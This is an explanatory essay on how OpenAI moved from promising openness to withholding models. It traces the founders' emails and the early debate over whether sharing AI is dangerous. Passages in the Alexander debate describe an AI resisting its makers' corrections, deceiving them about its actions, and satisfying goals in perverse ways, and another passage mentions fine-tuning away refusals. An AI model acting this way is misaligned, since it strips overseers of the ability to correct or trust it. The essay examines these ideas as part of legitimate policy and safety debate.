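# Why OpenAI Moved from Openness to Secrecy

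## What OpenAI is, and what "open" can mean

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, a widely used artificial intelligence (AI) program. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2015) expected to spend very little of it in the first few years. The laboratory set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised again on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company with a duty to advance a stated mission as well as earn returns). When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The deal also removed the caps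 on investors' profits, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised $122 billion in a single round, at a valuation of $852 billion. By December it claimed 1.2 billion weekly users and was seeking up to $20 billion more, with a stock market listing planned for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian account of Financial Times reporting.

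OpenAI's founders linked its name to a promise to share any patents, spread AI widely, and encourage researchers to publish. Versions of the founding text differ slightly on how widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) includes the phrase "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely". Eleven years after the founding, outsiders cannot download the company's strongest models or read how it trained them, yet more people use its products than ever. Whether OpenAI counts as open depends on what one expects a developer to share.

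### Seven things a developer can share

To build a modern AI model, engineers write code that sets its structure and training procedure, and they gather training data, which for a chatbot means an enormous quantity of text. The training program works through the data and adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model's outputs improve. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. To use the model after training, someone loads the weights onto a computer and gives the model an input. A developer can publish or withhold the code, the data and the weights separately, and can also share things that are not part of the model.

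Published science means papers that set out methods and results, which anyone may try to reproduce. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that a paper alone is often not enough to reproduce a neural network's results, because they depend heavily on settings that the original team tuned by hand and on the machines it used.

Training code leaves less to guesswork. Anyone who has it can repeat the procedure, provided they also have suitable data and enough computing power.

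Without the data a model was trained on, nobody can train a second model in quite the same way or check where the first one picked up a mistake. Developers often keep this data private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, acknowledges that some have legitimate reasons, such as protecting people's privacy or a competitive advantage.

The weights are the model itself, so anyone who downloads them can run, copy and modify it on their own computers. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. A hospital might do this to adapt a general model to medical notes, and someone else might do it to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Özcan and colleagues stressed that such changes take little money or effort and that a release cannot be undone. A licence can forbid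 certain uses, but the developer has few means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cited reports that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Hosted access is closer to a streaming service. The customer sends a question to the developer's computers and gets an answer back, but the weights stay on those computers. The developer sets the price and the rules, can watch for abuse, and can close an account or retire a model. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 to ChatGPT users around the world without giving them the weights.

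Safety methods are techniques for preventing accidents and misuse, and for testing whether the prevention works. A company can share them without sharing the rest of its technology. Volvo, for example, let rival carmakers use its three-point seat belt design, which they could do without the plans for Volvo's engines. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It expected to publish less of its ordinary research in future and to put more weight on sharing work about safety, policy and standards.

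Finally, a developer can disclose what its systems are able to do, which may be important for others to know even if it reveals no technique. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI stated that its model GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Krakovna put this kind of disclosure in a separate category. She distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as a laboratory's goals, forecasts and timelines, and who sits on its ethics board.

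### Open in one way, closed in another

People often confuse these meanings in public debate, most commonly open weights with open source. In software, open source means that the code is public and that anyone may change and redistribute it. An AI model with downloadable weights usually falls short of that, because outsiders cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the formal definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. Mozilla also described a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, but such releases are rare, and the term "open source" is often used loosely. When OpenAI released two downloadable models under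 the name gpt-oss in August 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, announced them in a post titled *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), although OpenAI had published the weights but not the training data.

A company can be open about some parts of a product and closed about others. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company publicised in some detail what the model had done, including finding 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and developing working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux operating system. OpenAI gave 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs, to the volunteers and firms who maintain Linux. But only a small group of vetted customers could use the model, which stayed with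 OpenAI.

Other laboratories also combine open and closed releases. Meta kept its Muse Spark model proprietary from April 2026, then released an open-weight version in the autumn. *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, in The Indian Express, attributes the release to competition with Chinese developers. Krakovna imagined dividing a single program in a similar way. A laboratory might publish the objective function, the code that specifies a system's goal, and keep secret the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to build the system.

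People who ask for openness may want two different things. The first is wide use, so that a student in Lagos and a banker in London can both put questions to the same system. Hosted access provides this, and OpenAI relies on it when it describes its mission. In March 2026 it argued that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI was to put it in people's hands early. The second is independence from the developer, which requires having the weights or knowing enough to build an equivalent. A company can serve a billion users and still be the only one able to switch the system off. Someone whose main fear is concentration of power, meaning that one company, state or person gains outsized control through sole possession of advanced AI, will care much more about independence.

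### How far AI can go, and how fast

How much any of this matters turns on how capable AI will become, and a handful of terms recur in that argument.

OpenAI set itself the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of whether it is conscious or reasons as people do, and the word "most" leaves room for jobs at which people remain better. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. An AGI in the Charter's sense might be a better accountant than most accountants, while a superintelligence would also be a better physicist, military planner and persuader than any person alive.

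The capability ceiling is the highest level of ability that AI can reach. It could be near the human range, perhaps because thinking harder gains little on most problems, or it could be far above it. Nobody knows which. OpenAI's founding announcement described human performance on virtually every intellectual task as "the extreme case", which could reflect a belief that the ceiling is low or simply a failure to consider abilities beyond the human level.

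Takeoff is the transition from weak AI to superhuman AI, and the usual dispute is over its speed. A hard takeoff would happen so quickly, over days or weeks in some versions, that people would have little time to react. The standard explanation is that an AI good at AI research improves its own design, the improved version does better research, and the cycle repeats. A slow takeoff would take years or decades, because building chip factories, running experiments and gathering data take time that greater intelligence can only partly reduce.

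How capable AI can become (its ceiling) and how quickly it gets there (its takeoff) are separate questions, though people often treat them as one question about how dramatic AI will be. AI could improve quickly and then stop near human level, or improve slowly for forty years and end far beyond anything a person can do. Estimating the ceiling requires evidence about what intelligence can accomplish at its limit, while estimating the speed of takeoff requires evidence about bottlenecks and feedback along the way. A hard takeoff, as defined here, ends in superhuman AI, so it requires a high ceiling. But AI could also reach a high ceiling slowly, so believing that it will one day far exceed us doesn't settle how much warning there will be.

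The control problem is the difficulty of making a very capable AI do what its makers intend. King Midas, who was ruined by getting exactly what he asked for, is the old illustration. The problem differs from misuse, in which an AI does what a dangerous owner wants, such as helping a thief steal. An honest laboratory has a control problem if its AI pursues something the staff never wanted. That problem should get harder as AI becomes more capable, because people would have to check the work of a system that understands it better than they do.

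Compute is the hardware and running time used for AI. Training a leading model takes a vast amount of it over a limited period, and serving the model to customers takes more for as long as they keep using it. In 2026 OpenAI called lasting access to compute its strategic advantage. Compute also limits what sharing can achieve, because people who are given the code still need the hardware to run it. Krakovna worried that if the full code of an AGI were released, anyone with enough computing power could run it. That group is smaller than the general public, but not necessarily better intentioned. Smaller models loosen the limit, since many more people own machines that can run them.

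### What OpenAI shared and withheld, 2015 to 2026

| Date | What OpenAI shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A promise to encourage publication and share patents | Nothing announced |
| April 2016 | Code for Gym, a toolkit for testing learning programs | Nothing announced |
| April 2018 | Its Charter, with notice that it expected to publish less | Nothing at once |
| February 2019 | A paper on GPT-2, a text generator, and a small version of the model | The full model, training data and training code |
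| November 2019 | The weights of the full GPT-2 | Training data |
| June 2020 | Hosted access to GPT-3 for approved developers, after a paper on its methods | Weights |
| September 2022 | The weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model | Training data |
| November 2022 | Free hosted access to ChatGPT | Weights and training data |
| March 2023 | Hosted access to GPT-4 and a report of its test results | Weights, model size, training data and training methods |
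| August 2025 | The weights of two gpt-oss models | Training data |
| September 2026 | Hosted access to GPT-6 Astra and news of its hacking ability | Weights |
| November 2026 | News of what GPT-6 Cyber can do, and hosted access for vetted customers | Weights, and access for everyone else |

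## The founding case for sharing AI widely

OpenAI's founders promised to share their work for two reasons. They believed that spreading AI widely would stop any one company from controlling it, and they expected good researchers to prefer a laboratory that let them publish. Many of their emails about this are now public, some released by OpenAI and others through a lawsuit that Musk later brought against the company. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

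### Getting there before Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top fifty or so people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology so that it "belongs to the world", but the staff would get start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

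Musk feared DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, more than any other rival. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he believed its aim was "one mind to rule the world".

These beliefs add up to an argument for sharing. Advanced AI will arrive whatever any one group decides. A few rich companies employ many of the people who could build it, so one of them, probably Google, will have it first. If that company alone had the technology, it would have power over everyone else and would answer to its shareholders. Sharing the technology widely would prevent any one group from using sole possession of it to dominate the rest. A laboratory that cares about the outcome should therefore catch up with Google and give away what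 it learns.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then a doctoral student at Stanford, explained the worry about companies in *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), an interview from the days after the launch. He saw no threat from AI in the next five or ten years beyond the ordinary risks of relying on automation. Over several decades, though, he thought there was perhaps a 1 per cent chance of something "crazy and groundbreaking", and multiplying that chance by the consequences of a few companies having a monopoly on it began to sound scary to him. This is a reasonable way to think about unlikely disasters, but it applies equally to the small chance that someone does something terrible with a published system, so anyone who uses it has to compare the two dangers.

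Altman's first detailed plan, which he sent to Musk on 24 June, was less open than the argument for sharing AI widely would suggest. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. But a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He expected an ongoing discussion about which work to open-source and which to withhold. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

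The plan had two aims. Altman wanted a well-meaning non-profit to develop general AI before a company did, and he wanted ordinary people to have the power it gave. The non-profit could achieve the first aim without publishing anything. It could even keep the system to itself and share the benefits, as a charity might give away a medicine but keep the recipe secret. Publishing how to build general AI makes sense if one thinks that nobody, however well-meaning, should be the only one to know. On that view, putting five trustees in charge of the world's first general AI would also concentrate power.

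Altman also planned for technology that might be too dangerous to release. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, he told Musk by email that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). Researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk's reply dealt with the corporate structure and did not mention the rule.

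### The public promise

OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015, the week the field's biggest technical conference met in Montreal. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged", but not required, to publish papers, blog posts or code. The founders presented OpenAI's non-profit status as the reason it could share its work. Altman told the news site Quartz that the group had "no fiduciary duty to shareholders", so he hoped to collaborate with a wide range of companies and universities.

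Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs three days earlier. Both men wrote that OpenAI would spread AI technology "as broadly as possible", with no exception for safety. The launch-day copy in Conn added the word "safely", which would let OpenAI withhold a dangerous system and still keep its promise. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence with "safely" the next day, but the blogger Scott Alexander quoted it without the word on 17 December, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. Either OpenAI had cut the word within a week or Alexander used a shortened version.

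Musk and Altman left less room for exceptions when they talked to the technology journalist Steven Levy around the same time. In the passages Alexander quoted, Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone, not just Google. He said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that people who adapted it would not have to share their versions.

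### The "Dr. Evil" answer

Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. Musk said the founders had debated that question quite a bit. According to a biography of Musk quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), they had discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because competing systems would check each other. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

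Altman told Levy that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He thought it far more likely that a great many AIs would similarly "work to stop the occasional bad actors" than that a single, vastly more powerful AI would turn out well. He said that if that one system went wrong, or if Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing would counteract it.

Altman did not deny that Dr. Evil would get the technology. He accepted that sharing AI makes misuse more common but argued that it makes the worst case less bad. Similarly, a city with a thousand petty criminals and a working police force is safer than one with a single criminal whom nobody can arrest.

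But the comparison leaves out a large middle ground. Musk described the choice to Levy as one between many AIs and a small number of them, while Altman argued mostly against there being just one. Several companies, including Google and Facebook, were already working on advanced AI in 2015. Five or six rival companies of similar strength, with governments watching them, would also provide checks and balances, and Dr. Evil would find it harder to get a copy. To justify giving AI to everyone, the founders needed to show that a handful of owners would be much more dangerous than a billion. Karpathy's concern about the incentives of profit-making companies offers some support, since companies that all want the same thing may not check each other very well, but this argument is weaker than the one against a single all-powerful machine.

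### What OpenAI put in its legal papers

The founders also wrote openness into OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which is dated 8 December 2015 and attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. Under its third article, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This wording makes open-sourcing an aim and leaves someone, presumably the board, to decide when it applies. The terms on money are much stricter. OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets may ever benefit a private person.

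OpenAI told California in the form that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Plans and capabilities are what Krakovna called strategic information, and sharing them goes beyond the promise about papers and patents.

OpenAI made more specific promises when it applied to the US tax authority for charitable status in 2016. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press story, it undertook to release its research results regularly and to share software under open-source licences. It said it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies. It also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. This was compatible with open-source licensing, in which an owner gives others permission to use its software, but an owner who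 releases one program this way can still withhold the next.

OpenAI's staff understood that there would be exceptions to sharing. When Fan asked what would happen if the laboratory found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, Karpathy compared the situation to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique with great potential for both good and harm. Scientists had just held a conference in Washington on how to proceed with it, and OpenAI would likewise "have to talk about it". He added that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, and that in this sense its name was "a misnomer", although sharing was the default. Altman's remark to Levy that everything would be available to everyone was the outlier among the founding group's statements that month. Karpathy's description is closer to the private emails and the certificate.

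### Openness as a way to hire

Musk gave a more practical reason for the announcement when he sent Altman his draft on 8 December, writing that the "whole point" of the release was to attract top talent. Brockman had said in November that he wanted the text to appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire. He also wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that talked about humanity winning rather than any particular company, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution.

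Even the size of the donation was partly meant to impress. Musk objected to announcing $100 million because it would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

OpenAI could not easily compete on pay. Its early offer letters gave a salary of $175,000, while one member of the founding team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore rival offers.

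OpenAI could offer researchers the freedom to publish with little sacrifice. Scientists build their reputations on published work, and those who leave a university for a company risk losing the chance to publish. Karpathy told Fan that he had got into trouble for sharing too much from inside companies, and that he "really, really" enjoyed being able to write openly about his research. He conceded that the big laboratories had begun to publish a good deal, partly because so many of their staff came from universities. But he thought that companies had no strong incentive to share and kept much of their work secret. He considered tools such as TensorFlow, Google's program for building neural networks, a tiny part of what Google knew. OpenAI's openness also brought in outside help, including offers of computing hardware from strangers.

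It is unclear how many people joined OpenAI because of its openness. Karpathy said he joined mainly because of who else was on the team. But the founders thought openness helped with recruiting. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote in an email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". In the same email, he predicted that OpenAI would become less open later.

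Sharing research to attract staff would make as much sense for a laboratory studying batteries, since it doesn't depend on how powerful AI will become or who should control it. This reason for openness also weakens with success, because a famous and wealthy laboratory has other ways to recruit. If OpenAI had shared its work only to hire, we would expect it to share less as it grew, whatever its leaders believed about the dangers of AI.

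### What has to be true for many AIs to be safe

Altman's reply about Dr. Evil depends on some assumptions that he did not spell out to Levy. The most basic is that the holders of AI are roughly equal in power. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in answer to a *Wired* fact-checker's question that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check.

Publishing research makes people more equal if ideas are what they lack. In February 2016 Sutskever thought this was the case. He told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing, that top people produced those ideas, and that large computing clusters helped but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he was reporting that a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to remain competitive. When compute is scarce, a published method most helps whoever has the most hardware,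 which in those years was Google. Altman's promise that people could adapt OpenAI's work without sharing their versions made this worse. The founders had no way to make others share in return, so Google could read everything OpenAI published, add its own secret research, and stay ahead.

Defence also has to keep pace with attack. If a billion people have powerful AI and one in a million wants to do serious harm, there are a thousand attackers. If their attacks are slow and local, like bank robberies, the good majority can contain them. But if one attack can kill millions of people before anyone notices, as an engineered virus might, the other 999,999,000 users don't help much unless their AIs can detect the disease and find a treatment about as fast as it spreads. The outcome depends much less on the share of good people than on whether the particular weapon is easier to use than to stop.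 Karpathy told Fan that biology destroying the world was a far more pressing worry than AI doing so.

The founders also assumed that people can control their AI. They wanted it to be "an extension of individual human wills", which it cannot be unless someone solves the control problem. Many uncontrolled AIs would not protect anyone from Dr. Evil. The founders hoped for independent AIs, but AIs built from the same OpenAI code may share the same faults and so fail to check each other. In December 2015, Karpathy said, OpenAI was not actively working on AI safety, and most of the research it had in mind looked conventional.

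Finally, the case for sharing assumes that progress leaves people time to respond. They need months or years to copy a new system, learn to use it and build defences. If the first group to reach a powerful AI is a week ahead of everyone else, and a week is enough to gain a decisive advantage, publishing the method afterwards won't undo that advantage. Karpathy gave Fan reasons to expect either sudden or gradual progress. He thought chimp-level AI would be as frightening as human-level AI, because evolution went from chimps to people quickly by its own standards, and researchers might just as easily overshoot into superintelligence. But he was reassured that progress in his field, though fast and accelerating, had always been incremental. OpenAI's case for sharing was sound only if that pattern continued, and Alexander objected within a week that it might not.

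## The early objection that openness is dangerous

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with many readers in Silicon Valley, published his objection on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. Musk saw it soon afterwards, when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent it to him. Alexander thought the founders were wrong to focus on who would control advanced AI, because he doubted that anyone would control it.

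### The home-made atomic bomb

H.G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* predicted atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag. Alexander began by imagining that some rich and educated people had taken the idea seriously by 1920 and feared that the first country to get the bomb would rule the world. In his story, they pay for their own research and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one country to corner the supply. So they invent a bomb that needs no uranium. Anyone can build it from the parts of a Model T Ford engine, but any mistake in building it sets off an explosion that destroys half the planet. The inventors are pleased to have made a nuclear monopoly impossible and send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

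Nobody in Alexander's story means any harm, but the world ends because the bomb is hard to build correctly and a great many people try. Altman had told Levy that good people with AI would contain Dr. Evil, but good people with bombs can't undo an accident with someone else's bomb. Alexander thought that if Dr. Evil ever used a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have managed to control it.

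Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race, and she is willing to test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. He will win any fair race, because skipping the tests is quicker. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with the best researchers all joining Dr. Good. But if she publishes her team's findings while she is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI she was holding back.

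The argument has these steps:

1. AI may go from far below human ability to far above it so quickly that people have no time to correct mistakes.
2. A very capable AI may pursue something its makers never intended and resist their attempts to change it.
3. Developers can reduce this danger only by testing for a long time before they switch on a powerful system.
4. Testing slows a developer down, so a careless developer who starts level with a careful one will finish first.
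5. If the careful developer publishes its findings, the careless one starts level.
6. Publishing therefore lets the most careless developer in the world decide when superhuman AI arrives. If AI improves that fast and is that hard to control, the human race will probably not survive.
7. Control of AI by one company, which OpenAI hoped to prevent by sharing, would be much less bad than that.
8. So laboratories should not publish how to build advanced AI.

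The argument doesn't require certainty about a hard takeoff, because even a modest chance of losing the whole human race matters a great deal. Karpathy had used the same reasoning to argue against monopoly. Alexander seems to have softened his own claim about the odds. A copy of his Slate Star Codex essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, appears to be an earlier version. In it he wrote that he thought we do live in a world where AI becomes superhuman quickly and is very difficult to control without preparation. In the current version, he asks what would happen if progress were not slow and control were not easy.

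### Why AI might improve suddenly

Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. He took much of his thinking about this from *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote a paper about openness.

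One of his reasons was a comparison with evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, he wrote, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagined an IQ scale for animals based on how much evolutionary work each one took. A nematode worm would score 1, a cow 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100. Lions often ate *Homo erectus*, but modern humans have to pass laws to avoid wiping out lions. If AI climbed this scale at a steady pace, it would spend a long time around the level of a cow and then pass through the human range almost before anyone noticed.

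Alexander also thought that fairly trivial limits hold back human intelligence. If the smartest people married each other for a few generations, they would have some very smart great-grandchildren, although nobody would have designed a new part of the brain. He inferred that the hard design work ends well below human level, and that the remaining limits are things like how large a brain can fit through the birth canal, which don't apply to computers. Once researchers had a cow-level AI, he thought, they might reach human level by setting the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by raising it to a trillion.

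A commenter, Gbdub, replied under the essay that blue whales have huge brains and no space programme, and that a tiny dog is smarter than a cow. Adding neurons to a cow's brain might only make a very smart cow. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a related difficulty in a March 2016 reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that mammal brains vary about ten-thousandfold in volume, yet their network diameter, a measure of how many steps separate one neuron from another, stays at about 2.6. Larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI resembles mammal brains in this respect, ten times as many neurons would need more than ten times as many connections. This makes Alexander's shortcut harder, though it doesn't rule it out.

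Hibbard also expected the first human-level AI to run on enormous computers and use them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden further jump. It would need knowledge too, some of which it would have to get by interacting with the world, and that takes time however clever it is.

In April 2016 the economist Robin Hanson made a broader case against a hard takeoff, though he was not replying to Alexander. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was studying the risks of AI, summarised his argument in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016). He argued that the human brain probably consists of many different modules, and that a single task may use several of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one. Complex systems such as ecosystems, economies and large programs usually get better through many small changes. A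 breakthrough might help an AI in one field, as Google's software had helped Google in one industry, but it wouldn't put the AI ahead of everybody at everything.

Hanson's view of human history also undermines Alexander's comparison with evolution. He cited Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that humans came to dominate other species mainly because they could pass on knowledge through culture, and that small genetic differences from other primates mattered less. On this account, the quick progress from spears to nuclear weapons is little evidence of what happens when a brain gets slightly better, because people's brains barely changed over that period and people advanced by having more to learn from each other. Hanson allowed that a large community of AIs might advance quickly in a similar way, but he pointed out that computers have long been able to share knowledge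 easily.

Hanson's other argument was that rivals copy innovations or trade for them, so an innovator usually gains a significant advantage but not a decisive one. His example was the Industrial Revolution, when Europe needed to trade and its inventions spread. The example is not very reassuring, because European countries ruled much of the world before the inventions had spread very far. Still, if Hanson was right, both sides in the dispute over OpenAI had less to fear. A careless developer who downloaded someone's research would not suddenly produce a superintelligence, and Google would have found it hard to keep a monopoly even without OpenAI.

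Open Philanthropy was less confident than Hanson. After talking to AI researchers, it saw some possibility that a few more advances as important as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would be enough for AI to match or exceed human intelligence in crucial ways. It thought these advances might let an AI learn to improve itself in many areas, even if the system was very complicated. Hanson's point about modules would then not apply, because nobody would have to improve each one by hand. Alexander's guess about scale has since held up better than his guess about speed. OpenAI's models became much more capable as it made them larger, but progress from GPT-2 to GPT-6 took seven years. A sudden jump could still come later.

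### What it means to have an AI

Altman and Musk had talked about everybody having AI, and Alexander objected that people can only have an AI in a useful sense if it does what they want. He gave Google Maps as an example of how hard this is. Its job is simple, excellent engineers have worked on it for years and tens of millions of people test it every day, yet it occasionally told someone to drive off a cliff. Google could fix such mistakes, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not accept the fix, even if it understood that they had never intended the behaviour. Alexander compared this to how we would fight aliens who arrived and told us that they had created us, had meant us to eat our children and would now like to correct the error.

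An AI that nobody can control gives its owners no power, so sharing copies doesn't spread power and a monopoly is less frightening. The main danger is then that someone will switch the AI on before researchers know how to control it, which becomes more likely as more people have it.

A commenter called Daniel gave the best early defence of OpenAI on this point. He treated the control problem as a prediction that bugs get worse as programs approach human intelligence, and said that researchers could test it. If an AI as smart as a rat turned out to be full of dangerous surprises, OpenAI would publish this, giving everyone good evidence for regulating the field. A non-profit could publish such a result when a company might not.

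Alexander replied that some faults may appear only in systems smart enough to invent things, so studying simpler systems would not reveal them. Evolution gave animals a sex drive that led them to reproduce, which worked for flatworms, rats and monkeys but worked less well once humans invented contraceptives. He borrowed another example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A dog asked to make you as happy as it can will lick you, and a person will buy you a present, but a superintelligence might open your skull and attach electrodes to your pleasure centre.

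Daniel accepted much of this and added that a human-level AI might deceive its makers about what it was doing. But he knew of a program that had won a space war game by destroying its own ships, so at least some of these faults turn up in weak systems. Tests on weak systems can therefore give a warning, though passing them is poor evidence that a much stronger system is safe. Daniel's argument supports less sharing than OpenAI had promised, because a laboratory can publish the bugs it finds without publishing the program that has them.

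### Fast or slow, easy or hard

Alexander summed up the choice as a trade-off between two possible worlds. If progress is slow and AI is easy to control, there will probably be many AIs of similar ability, and the main question will be who owns them. Sharing helps then because it stops anyone from gaining too much power as the only owner. If progress is fast and control is hard, sharing takes away the time that careful developers need, and the result is superhuman AI that nobody can correct.

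He said less about the mixed cases. If AI became powerful very quickly but remained obedient, he thought Dr. Evil would be a real worry after all, and that we "shouldn't be giving him all our research". So speed alone would make sharing dangerous. He gave no clear verdict on a world in which progress is slow and control is hard. Careless developers could still download other people's work, but their first failures would probably be small enough for everyone else to learn from. Daniel's case for open research is most persuasive in that world.

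Hibbard doubted even the part of the summary that favoured OpenAI. He agreed that progress would be slow but did not expect it to produce many AIs of roughly equal power. He thought the first ones would need so much hardware that only a few institutions could build them. Those institutions would use their AIs to make money, spend the money on better AIs and pull further ahead. A few large AIs would then shape the world people lived in, whatever OpenAI published.

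### Whether monopoly is the lesser evil

Alexander wasn't sure what future the founders wanted to prevent, so he considered several. One company might dominate an essential technology, but Microsoft had done that with Windows, and Apple and Google had overtaken it anyway. Only the rich might have AI, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and companies already gave away products as complex as Google Search. A company might use AI to exploit people, but the government could regulate it or break it up. An owner of AI could escape the government only by becoming stronger than the US military before anyone reacted, which would take the kind of rapid progress that makes sharing AI dangerous. Google might even secretly take over the world. Alexander would prefer constitutional government to rule by Larry Page, Google's co-founder, but he didn't think it would be anywhere near as bad as the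 probable destruction of the human race.

In *will openai inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), an angel investor who blogged about AI made a similar argument on 26 December. If AI can rapidly improve itself, the first one to start might gain a permanent lead in hours, so nobody should increase the chance that a careless person starts it. If it can't, smart people will soon catch up with whoever is ahead, so there is no monopoly to worry about. The investor was comfortable with leaving AI to universities, Google, Facebook and a few others, reasoning that Page and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, were already rich and had no reason to destroy the world. The post also suggested that Musk and Altman simply wanted a share of the profits from AI. OpenAI's legal papers made this hard to believe at the time, but it looks less far-fetched now that investors own much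 of the business.

Both arguments assume that a dangerous monopoly would have to arise suddenly, but Hibbard worried about a gradual one. He expected companies to offer AI free to the public and earn money from clients who wanted to influence people, as many internet services already did. An AI could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and eventually control society without confronting an army. Alexander relied on governments to write complicated regulations, but Hibbard thought AI was so complex that the companies could easily capture their regulators. His remedy was for the public to insist on knowing what AI systems are for and how they work. He gave the example of Volkswagen, whose emissions-control software did something different from what the company claimed. Volkswagen could hide this because the software was a trade secret.

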